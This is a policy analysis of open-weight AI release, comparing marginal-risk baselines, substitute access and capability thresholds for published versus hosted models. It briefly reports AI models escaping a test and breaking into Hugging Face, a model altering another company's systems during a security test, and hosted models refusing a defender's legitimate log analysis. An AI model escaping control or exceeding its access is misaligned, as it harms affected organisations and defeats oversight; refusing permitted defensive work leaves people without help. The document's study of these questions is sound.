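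Outside researchers can fill part of this gap after a model is public. In the 2026 interview, Guerra describes a study in which her team at RAND tested several open-weight models and removed their safeguards. The team found that the models' abilities were comparable to those of frontier models and that removing the safeguards was cheap and easy. A developer should have this kind of evidence before releasing a model.

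Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, would require worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning before release, and it calls for auditors to have full access to the weights. A developer could publish a model without restrictions only if the remaining risk was broadly acceptable for both the original and the versions others might make from it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. Z.AI helped write the framework, so the company's next open releases will be an early test of whether a major developer follows these recommendations and publishes the results.

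## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The harm that a published model adds depends on what attackers can already use, as well as on how dangerous they could make the model. A model that explains dangerous biology adds a lot if no other tool can do the same, and almost nothing if people can already download an equally good one. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk:

marginal risk = R(S + m) − R(S)

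Here m is the new model, S is the baseline set of tools that attackers could use without it, and R is the expected harm from misuse. People who agree on the definition can still disagree about which tools belong in S. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) found little evidence that open models pose marginal risk relative to either closed models or older technologies.

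### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a method, which they adapted from the way security specialists analyse threats to computer systems. It has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without open models.
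3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The researchers applied this list to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found that six had incomplete analyses. Four of them, on targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence for the fourth step. The biology study, from MIT, had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but people could also find such information online. The researchers call it "a cautionary tale" in a summary for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

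Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study does not show that the risk is small. Such a study leaves open whether the developer that wants to publish or the critic who objects must supply the missing evidence.

In their own analysis, the researchers rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Attackers already had good tools for finding software flaws, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. People had long made nonconsensual sexual images with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts target a particular person, ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, and had already caused harm.

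The low rating for software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that better models would not greatly change the balance between them. By 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 could turn some known flaws into working attacks, so a developer should not rely on the 2024 rating for a current model. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

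### The US government's 2024 report

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, adopted marginal risk as its standard in July 2024. President Biden had ordered a report on models with widely available weights, and the agency received 332 public comments. Commenters including Meta, Microsoft and GitHub urged the agency to judge open models by the risk they add.

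NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions on weights or to rule out future ones. This conclusion depended partly on a demanding definition of marginal risk. According to the report's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from each existing alternative: closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and weights that are already public.

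NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter asked the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during that time, because nobody can remove an ability from open models once one of them has it. But NTIA warned that evidence of harm might appear only after models with the ability exist. A government that waits for such evidence may not act until the runway has ended. As a partial solution, NTIA proposed testing the leading closed models, because they show what open models will probably be able to do next.

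The runway has since shortened, at least in hacking, where the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Commey notes that draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST told developers in January 2025 to consider marginal risk, and that the US government's AI Action Plan supported open-weight models that July. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do so little once the models were published. But Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with a baseline.

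### Three baselines and one release

The oldest baseline is **no AI at all**, which leaves an attacker with search engines, textbooks and other people. Comparing against it measures how much AI as a whole has increased the danger, which can change as models improve. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which AI models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. By August 2025, Zhang reports, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. However, that result compares models with experts rather than with people using the internet.

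The best hosted model is harder to use as a baseline because its safeguards may keep attackers from using its full capabilities. If a developer compares its open model with the hosted model without safeguards, it assumes that every attacker can jailbreak the hosted model, whereas a comparison with the safeguarded version assumes that none can. Kapoor and colleagues therefore advise examining how well the hosted safeguards work instead of assuming that closed models are safe.

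Comparing a new model with the best one already available for download shows most directly what releasing it openly would change. OpenAI used this baseline for gpt-oss, and it changes with every release.

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that would let 7 percent of novices complete a dangerous task. The developer will withhold the model if that share is more than 2 percentage points above the baseline. All the numbers are invented.

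| Baseline | Novices who succeed without the new model | Added by the release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 2% | 5 points | Withhold |
| Best hosted model, with safeguards working | 4% | 3 points | Withhold |
| Best hosted model, after a jailbreak | 9% | None | Publish |
| Best downloadable model | 6% | 1 point | Publish |

The model and the developer's tolerance are the same in every row. Two developers who both promise to publish only models with low marginal risk could therefore make opposite decisions about this model.

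Tse and colleagues base the scrutiny of an open release on how the model compares with the closed frontier. They recommend the most intensive testing for a model that exceeds the frontier, standard tests for one that matches it, and lighter measures for one well below it. This saves effort on weak models, but it could miss an important release. If every downloadable model is far behind the frontier, a new one can be well below the best hosted model and still give people who can't access the hosted model much more help than they had before.

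### How a public model raises the open threshold

If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another prevents little misuse and still denies its benefits to legitimate users. A developer that limits only the harm its own release adds can therefore publish a more capable model than it could if no rival had published a comparable one.

Suppose a developer is willing to add up to 10 units of expected harm, and the harm a model would do without safeguards doubles with every 4 months of progress. The developer's hosted safeguards let through a tenth of that harm, while a published model has no durable safeguards. If no other model is available, the developer may publish a model that would do up to 10 units of harm, or host one that would do up to 100 without safeguards. The threshold for open release is therefore about 13 months of progress below the threshold for hosting.

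Now suppose a rival has published a model that causes 40 units of harm. The developer cannot prevent that harm, so it may publish a model that causes 50 units, which is 10 more. It may host a model that would cause 140 units without safeguards, because the safeguards let through a tenth of the extra 100 units. The open threshold rises by about 9 months and the hosted threshold by about 2, leaving a gap of 6 months between them.

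If B is the harm from the best public model and L is the limit on added harm, the formula for the gap becomes:

gap = d × log2((B + L / r) / (B + L / (a × q)))

As before, d is the time harm takes to double, r is the harm remaining when hosted, and a × q is the harm remaining when published. With no public model (B = 0), this is the original formula, in which the developer's limit cancels out. When there is a public model, the gap depends on the limit. If the developer in the example accepted only 1 unit of added harm, the gap would be about 1 month, because neither form of release could go much beyond what the rival had already published.

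Marginal risk is therefore the most direct argument against a fixed, much lower threshold for open weights. It does not show that open release is safe. In the example, the public already faces four times the harm the developer would have accepted from its own release.

### When small additions become a large risk

Each release in a series can pass a marginal test even though together they create a danger that nobody would have accepted at the start. If 2 percent of novices can complete the dangerous task without AI, and five successive open models each add 2 percentage points, 12 percent can complete it after the fifth. Each developer stayed within its limit because it compared its model only with the previous one. Tse and colleagues repeat this warning from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and advise developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a different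 threshold.

A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, so later releases by other companies do not make the threshold easier to meet. But a single developer that refuses to publish on this basis may prevent very little harm. In the example with four baselines, withholding the model would keep novices' success rate from rising from 6 percent to 7, but would not bring it back to 2.

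The better baseline therefore depends on who is deciding. A developer acting alone needs to know what its own decision will change, and the closest measure of this is a comparison with the best model already available for download. A government, or a group of developers that can agree on a common rule, may be able to stop the whole series of releases, so it has more reason to measure the total increase in risk from a fixed date.

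A moving baseline also means that if one company publishes a dangerous model after little testing, every competitor, even a careful one, can cite it to justify publishing something similar. The company could also cite its own earlier mistake. NTIA rejected this reasoning, saying that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. A defender of marginal risk can correctly reply that refusing to publish does not remove the risk a rival's release has already created. But the new model would also become part of the baseline for the next developer, so a full estimate of its marginal risk should include the later releases it makes easier to justify.

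An existing model may also be a poor substitute for the new one. Two models can have the same average score even though only one can help with the step where an attacker is stuck. One may also need much more expensive equipment. Commey notes that the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. If a developer published a model as good as Kimi K3 that ran on one chip, its benchmark scores would be no higher, but many more people could run it themselves.

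Suppose the best downloadable model in the earlier example is so large that only one in five novices can use it. The other four have only the hosted model with its safeguards working. The average success rate before the release is then:

0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 4% = 4.4%

If everyone can run the new model, the average rises to 7 percent. The release then adds 2.6 points instead of 1, so the developer should withhold it under its own rule. If outside companies hosted the large model cheaply and without safeguards, the increase would fall back towards 1 point. A developer therefore needs to know who can use the existing model as well as how it scores.

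### Who loses time when a developer withholds a model

Commey's 2026 comparison of release policies centres on access to substitutes. In its scenario, a laboratory already has a model that people could use for attack or defence. Sophisticated adversaries have many ways to get a substitute, such as copying a hosted model's abilities or using a foreign release. Defenders spread across many organisations often have fewer ways, and opportunistic attackers fewer still.

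The mathematics assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute in any given month, however long it has been looking. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate publication therefore adds, on average:

q × e^(−λt)

In this formula, q is how useful the ability is to the group. Publication adds little for a group that would soon have found a substitute anyway. The table uses Commey's assumed baseline rates.

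| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Without one after 1 year | Without one after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Nearly all | Nearly all |

At these rates, withholding delays defenders more than the sophisticated adversaries it is meant to stop. If the ability is equally useful to both, publication helps defenders more. The result reverses when defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples of this, publication adds about 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders. The result can also reverse when the ability is much more useful for attack than for defence, even if adversaries would have found a substitute first.

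Suppose a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model does nothing to that state's ability but may deprive defenders of a tool. In this case, Commey finds that publication with removable safeguards is better than hosting if:

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI

The left side adds the yearly benefits of openness (Δb) to the harm that defenders prevent with the model (Δh), then subtracts the extra opportunistic misuse (Δm). On the right, ΔI is the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights, and ρ is the discount rate. A developer may therefore have good reason to withhold a model if publishing it would enable enough opportunistic attackers, even when the most powerful adversary gains nothing.

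Commey's results for 2,048 combinations of inputs support this. With the middle set of ranges, permanent hosting is the best policy in 25.3 percent of cases where adversaries find substitutes slowly and 12.9 percent of cases where they find them quickly. The amount of opportunistic misuse makes a larger difference. Hosting is best in 2.5 percent of cases with the least misuse and 38.2 percent of cases with the most. These comparisons use the lowest and highest quarters of each input's range.

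Giving selected defenders early access to the model helps only if they can use the time to put protection in place. If that takes them two years on average, and adversaries need three months to find a substitute for the model, a one-year head start has only an 11 percent chance of protecting a typical defender before the adversaries catch up. The length of a staged release is therefore weak evidence that it will work.

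Commey's model is also limited as a guide to marginal risk because it assumes that groups find substitutes independently and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. When a rival publishes a comparable model, everyone who can run it, including opportunistic attackers, gets a substitute on the same day. Commey's baseline therefore describes the period before such a release better than the period after it. Once a comparable model is public and cheap to run, a second release enables far fewer new attackers, and much of the case for withholding it disappears.

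Nobody has measured how long each group needs to find a substitute, or how many attackers would act only if they could download a model easily. Commey recommends that developers name the groups they expect to delay, list each group's alternatives, and reconsider a decision when new foreign weights appear or the cost of running existing models falls.

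## Arguments for one threshold for both forms of release

The case for withholding a new model is weaker when a comparable one is already public, but many people would object to a stricter threshold for open weights even if no such model existed. Some of their arguments would justify stopping both forms of release at the same capability. Others justify accepting more risk from open release because it has benefits that hosting cannot provide. Many are only arguments against banning open models, and someone who opposes a ban can still accept a lower threshold for publishing the most dangerous ones.

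Most of these arguments appear in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. At the time, US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. Twenty-five organisations signed at first, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face. A later version lists more than 200, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

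The signatories argue that open weights let businesses, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own models or paying a leading developer for every task. They expect competition to lower prices and want customers to be able to change suppliers. They acknowledge that open weights carry their own risks, including modified versions that are hard to trace, but reject prohibition as the answer. They don't name a capability at which a developer should stop publishing, so the letter is an argument only against bans. A company can sign it and keep its most dangerous models on its own servers, as OpenAI does.

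The signatories go further in one passage and ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would let developers keep publishing models until someone had been hurt. This standard suits hosted models better than published ones, because a developer can't correct a published model after the first incident.

### Defenders who need a model without restrictions

The signatories say people defending computer systems need models about as capable as those attackers use. Eight days earlier, Hugging Face had given them a good example in its account of its July break-in.

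Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how intruders got in through a malicious dataset, then collected credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI agents to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and code.

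The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware. They finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company.

Vetted access arranged before the attack might have prevented the refusals, but the staff would still have had to send the log to another company. Open weights solved both problems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to set up a capable model on their own hardware before they need it, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

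The case is weaker evidence for equal thresholds. The intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, and The Indian Express describes them as among the company's most advanced. GLM-5.2 could analyse the attack even though CAISI found it much weaker at hacking than the best American models. A lower threshold for open release that still allowed models like GLM-5.2 would have left Hugging Face just as well equipped. Still, reading a log after an attack is probably easier than stopping an attack in progress, so a single investigation doesn't show how capable a defender's model needs to be.

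Defensive uses could in principle make the two thresholds equal. Let h be the share of the harm from publication that defenders prevent only because they have the weights. As before, r is the share of harm that remains when the model is hosted, and a × q is the harm that remains when it is published, before counting this defence. The thresholds are equal when

h = 1 − r / (a × q)

Suppose hosted safeguards let through 40 percent of the harm from cyberattacks, and the published model has no durable safeguards but creates no extra exposure. For publication to do no more harm than hosting, defenders would have to prevent 60 percent of the harm from publication. If hosted safeguards let through only 5 percent of biological harm, defenders would have to prevent 95 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that the better a host's safeguards are, the larger the share of harm defenders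 have to prevent.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that they would achieve this in biology. In a reply to the letter, published by Anthropic on 27 July, he says wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines.

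Amodei's example is a prediction, and he says testing before release should answer the question. But the letter's signatories offer no evidence about biology either. Their main comparison is with open-source software, which they say has become more secure because many people can inspect it. People who run flawed software usually want it fixed, but someone using a model to plan an attack wants to keep the dangerous ability, and outside researchers who discover it can't remove it from that person's copy.

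The need for defensive tools is a good reason to accept somewhat more risk from open release in cybersecurity. It would justify equal thresholds only if defenders prevented most of the additional harm from open release, and there is little reason to expect that in biology.

### Wide access as a check on power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is less worried about giving dangerous abilities to many people than about leaving them with a few. He argues in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026, that safety depends on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects trials would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, one person with a superhuman ability to hack could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that ability, people would use it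 to secure their systems.

Zuckerberg expects the police and armed forces to have more computing power than criminals, and therefore to get more out of the same models. He expects that they would sometimes have better models too. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

Zuckerberg's examples are most convincing where one person's ability can offset another's. In court, each side can answer the other before a judge, and the owner of a computer system can repair it before an attacker arrives. But if someone releases a dangerous virus, nobody is protected from infection because millions of other people have equally good models. He treats biology separately and calls for "additional humility" because history offers so little guidance.

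Wide access also doesn't always require open weights. Meta plans to offer free hosted assistants to billions of people but to publish only "some" of its models. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Under his 2026 plan, Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model meets them.

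Hosted access leaves people dependent on the host. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that open weights are the only way to truly own an AI model. A company can change the rules of a hosted service or close it, which would give it a great deal of power over its users if AI becomes essential to work and public life.

Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate power, but he doubts that publishing weights would do much to change that. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thinks open weights merely shift power towards whoever has the most chips. He would rather use courts and other institutions to limit AI companies' power, with rules that leave room for open models and address their particular risks.

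The hardware needed to run a model like Kimi K3 supports his point. But outside companies can also host a published model, so open weights spread control over access more widely, even if not everyone has the hardware to run the model themselves.

A developer could accept more risk of misuse from open release because publishing a model makes another serious harm, the concentration of power, less likely. Nobody has measured how much less likely, and the reduction would have to be large to justify equal thresholds. The argument is more convincing against a very wide gap between the thresholds, which would give companies with closed models a longer lead over everyone else.

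Another part of Zuckerberg's plan could bring the thresholds closer together by weakening the safeguards on hosted models. He wants Meta's assistants to have a fully private mode, in which even Meta cannot see what people do. This would protect users from surveillance, but Meta could no longer monitor private conversations for misuse. Unless other safeguards made up for the loss, its hosted models would do more harm at the same level of capability, and Meta would have to lower the threshold for hosting them.

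### Stopping the harm elsewhere

A model's dangerous answer doesn't injure anyone until someone acts on it, so some opponents of restrictions would focus on the later steps of an attack.

In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank applies this argument to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Besides information, an attacker needs practical experience, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and has to get past purchase controls and DNA order screening and avoid detection. Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, thinks Congress should strengthen biosecurity directly instead of restricting open models. Zuckerberg likewise expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge, and wants regulators to approve new treatments faster.

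For cyberattacks, the later steps include finding and repairing flaws. Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers who can help protect critical systems. This would give the government a head start without delaying the public release.

These proposals work only if the controls are in place before models can help people carry out severe attacks, and if attackers cannot avoid them. Amodei's worry about widely available materials challenges the second condition, because controls on purchases do little if an attacker can use ordinary supplies. Models may also weaken some of the obstacles Frank lists, since the best models already score close to experts on tests of practical laboratory knowledge.

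In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations for governments that calls for large investments in society's resilience in addition to duties for AI developers. It warns that outbreak surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take years to build. A government can both screen DNA orders and restrict the most dangerous models, so the value of screening is not in itself a reason to leave models unrestricted.

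Such controls do not necessarily bring the two thresholds closer together. Suppose better screening prevents 75 percent of the harm from both hosted and published models, and harm doubles every 4 months. A developer could then raise both thresholds by two doublings, or 8 months of progress. If the threshold for open release was 13 months below the one for hosting, the gap would stay the same.

A company that makes DNA probably can't tell which model a customer used, so it is reasonable to assume that screening is equally effective for hosted and published models. The same assumption is less reasonable for police work. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems, but companies can do this only for hosted models, because those are the ones they have account records for. If the police stop 60 percent of the harm from a hosted model but only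 20 percent of the harm from a published one, 40 percent remains for the hosted model and 80 percent for the published one. The remaining share is twice as large for the published model, so the gap grows by one doubling, or 4 months.

The argument for downstream controls is therefore mainly an argument against bans. Frank also opposes any rule that would prohibit open models above a certain capability. His argument would support that position only if the controls kept the harm from even the most capable open model within acceptable limits. He adds that hosted models can give much of the same help and that foreign open models will remain available, but the strength of those points depends on how good hosted safeguards are and which substitutes exist.

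### Waiting for the first serious harm

Alexander accepts that criminals will misuse open models and doubts that publishing ever more capable weights can continue indefinitely, but he opposes spending political effort on restrictions now. In his view, societies resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after a smaller one. He argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects a government to ban open weights as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills even two people. Zuckerberg also favours adjusting Meta's approach to biological risk if harmful cases begin to appear.

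Astral Codex Ten gives a strong objection to this argument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that perhaps nobody will attempt one while AI gives attackers only a little help, and the first warning could be a catastrophe. Going from making attackers twice as effective to making them a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or about three years at one doubling every four months. If serious attempts happen independently, the chance of none in that time is 5 percent if they average one a year and 37 percent if they average one every three years.

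Alexander thinks it more likely that AI will also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone will alarm governments soon enough. He may be right about hacking, because attacks are common and people would notice the damage. But a ban after the first serious attack would only stop later models from adding to the danger.

His argument is also about how campaigners should use their influence. A developer can withhold its own model without persuading a government, so the political drawbacks of acting early are no reason for it to publish. At most, the argument supports delaying a general ban.

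### The same rules for open and closed models

Others argue that rules should depend on what a model can do, not on how people get access to it. On this view, publishing a model's weights should neither exempt a developer from duties nor add new ones.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says developers should have to reduce the risks of every model to an acceptable level, whether or not they publish the weights. He uses this principle to demand more oversight of open models. He wrote in August, after the Trump administration had left them out of a voluntary federal testing programme.

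MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that altered another company's systems during a security test after a mistake by an outside testing company gave it internet access. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to test the hosted version for such behaviour but exempt 1.2 because people can download it.

MacCarthy would ban models that fail their tests, including open ones. Critics object that published weights spread around the world within minutes and that only law-abiding companies would obey a ban. He answers that the government could act against the sites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run the models. This would make the models harder to find, though he acknowledges that reaching companies abroad would take cooperation with other countries, especially China.

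The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the federal exemption and draws the opposite conclusion. It points out that open and closed models differ in their security and in what happens to them after release, and argues that treating them identically would create paperwork without protecting people equally. The differences are real, but they don't justify an exemption. If a test designed for hosted models provides too little information about a published one, the government needs a better test for published models.

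Amodei's statement calls for the same safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", but not for a ban on open models. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated one, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He says forbidding American businesses to use open models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would also restrict sales of advanced chips to China and act against large-scale distillation.

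He also writes that open models "do potentially present a higher risk than closed models", because developers have little control over them after release. But he wants tests to determine whether this extra risk exists and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions new training methods that might make open models safer. He agrees with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses, but he disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

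Anthropic sells access to closed models, so stricter treatment of open ones could help its business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Some of the letter's signatories have commercial interests too, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run open models.

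Anthropic's June framework would reduce the burden on small companies. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small developer could therefore publish a dangerous model without being covered by the framework. Anthropic acknowledges that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

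### Whether the same test means the same pass mark

Amodei does not say in his statement what result would keep a developer from releasing a model, or whether that result would be the same for both forms of release. Alexander calls the statement ambiguous. In it, Amodei praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but Alexander says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

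Anthropic's framework calls for regulators to hold all covered models "of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", but this does not necessarily mean a single capability threshold. In one of the enforcement schemes it offers, a regulator could act if a developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their active safeguards. Under that standard, two equally capable models can get different results if only one has effective safeguards.

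As an example with invented figures, suppose a regulator accepts up to 10 units of expected harm from any model. Safeguards on hosted models let through a tenth of the harm, and published models have no durable safeguards.

| Harm without safeguards | Harm when hosted | Harm when published | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 0.8 units | 8 units | Host or publish |
| 60 units | 6 units | 60 units | Host only |
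| 150 units | 15 units | 150 units | Neither |

Applying the same test and the same limit on harm to open and hosted release still produces a different capability threshold for each. MacCarthy presents his demand that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level as equal treatment, but it also produces two thresholds.

The regulator could instead set a single pass mark for capability. If it stopped every model that would do more than 10 units of harm without safeguards, the developer could not host the second model in the table, even though hosting it would do only 6 units. If the regulator raised the mark to 100 units to allow hosting, the developer could also publish that model, which would do six times the acceptable harm.

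The best reason to accept those drawbacks is that a single capability threshold doesn't require regulators to trust a company's claims about its safeguards. Testers could apply it before the developer had decided how to release the model, and a host could not pass by promising protections that later failed. If regulators think hosted safeguards are unreliable, a low threshold for both forms of release is defensible. But this argument supports stricter rules for hosting, which few supporters of open weights are asking for.

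Mistakes would also be harder to correct after an open release. In extreme cases, Anthropic's framework would let a regulator require a developer to restrict access to a model it had already deployed. A developer could not comply once it had published the weights. Even if the same limit on harm applies to both forms of release, a regulator therefore has good reason to ask for stronger evidence before it lets a developer publish weights.

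## How far below the hosted threshold the open one should sit

Proposals for how far below the hosted threshold to set the open one are hard to compare because they measure the gap in different ways. Tse and colleagues leave its size to judgement. Other proposals measure it in levels on a capability scale, in months of delay, or by a model's position relative to the models people can already download.

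The gap formula measures distance in months of progress, so different rules can be compared on the same scale. If hosted safeguards let through a tenth of the harm, published models have no durable safeguards, and harm doubles every 4 months, the open threshold belongs about 13 months below the hosted one. These inputs are invented, so the result is useful for judging whether a rule is strict or lax under stated assumptions, but not for determining the right gap.

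### A margin left to judgement

Tse and colleagues start from the red and yellow lines in a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Lab. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome in an area such as cyberattacks or biological threats. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safety measures. They argue that a developer of open weights needs a different margin of safety from these lines, a point for which they cite Raman and colleagues, and they use four dimensions to judge how large it should be:

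- **Deployment environment (E)** is where people run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
- **Threat source (T)** is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from a criminal to an accident during fine-tuning.
- **Enabling capability (C)** is what the model can do without added safeguards, including what a well-resourced group could get from it by further training.
- **Societal resilience (R)** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

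A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Publishing a model makes the environment more permissive and lets more people misuse it, so a model with the same ability crosses the threshold sooner. Tse and colleagues want developers to make one overall judgement instead of testing each dimension separately.

In the gap formula, E and T determine how much more harm a model does when published than when hosted, so they have the largest effect on the distance between the thresholds. C and R mainly determine how high both thresholds are. Tse and colleagues add that the open threshold could rise over time if people use open models to find threats and build defences.

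Resilience is difficult to use in this way because published weights can spread to any country. A country with good DNA screening and well-maintained networks may be able to withstand misuse that its neighbour cannot, but a developer cannot publish the weights to only one of them.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it may publish the weights with documentation and ways for users to report problems. In the yellow zone, it may offer only restricted or staged access, such as an API, a gated download or access for vetted researchers. In the red zone, it suspends the release. A developer hosting a yellow-zone model can rely on customer checks and filters, but publishing the weights removes these safeguards, so Tse and colleagues reserve unrestricted release for the green zone.

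Tse and colleagues give no weights for the four dimensions and no score at which green becomes yellow, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones and neither could show that the other was wrong. A developer that wants to publish could call its model green, and outsiders would have little to check the claim against.

One of their recommendations could produce a definite gap, however. They say that estimates of residual risk are less certain for open weights, and that developers should report this uncertainty and take it into account later. Suppose a developer accepts 10 units of expected harm, and its best estimate for a model is 6 units whether it hosts or publishes. If the plausible range is 4 to 8 units for hosting and 2 to 18 for publication, a developer that compares the top of the range with its limit can host the model but not publish it. Better tests of the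 model would reduce the uncertainty and so narrow the gap.

### Stopping where hosted models first need safeguards

A developer that already rates its models on a scale could publish only those below the level at which hosted models need added safeguards. On OpenAI's scale, it would publish models below High and host High models behind safeguards. The three zones lead to much the same rule, because hosted models need extra protection in the yellow zone.

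If a model would be acceptable on a server with no special safeguards, giving up control of it removes little protection. The developer therefore sets the open threshold where a model without safeguards would do as much harm as the developer is willing to accept, and stops publishing models at that point. Good safeguards let the developer host models well beyond this threshold but don't change it, so the developer can set it without knowing how well those safeguards work.

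This rule is the easiest to justify, but it needs two corrections. Developers set their existing thresholds for hosted models, which they can withdraw if a test turns out to be wrong. If publishing a model doubles people's exposure to it, the open threshold should be one doubling lower, which is 4 months in the example. The developer also has to rate the version of the model that an attacker could produce by modifying it.

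Levels are also wide, so a model far below High and one that narrowly misses it get the same treatment, although a small testing error matters only for the second. Because each company defines its own levels, a "one level lower" rule would put the open threshold in a different place at each company.

### Conditions that tighten as models improve

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose graduated restrictions instead of a single cutoff. They would let developers publish most models and apply stricter conditions to more capable ones. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to the weights.

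Their precedents for the restricted tier include UK Biobank, a medical database that admits only approved users and holds them to security standards. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Özcan and colleagues want common tiers because the outcome currently depends on which company decides. In 2025, Anthropic kept Opus 4 behind extra protections, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks and came with few constraints. They acknowledge that these benchmarks differ from whatever Anthropic used to judge risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest. The companies had no shared test that could have settled the question.

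*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a shorter article by the same three authors, makes a related complaint about gpt-oss. OpenAI compared it, without outside oversight, with other available models, which the article calls "a moving target". DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

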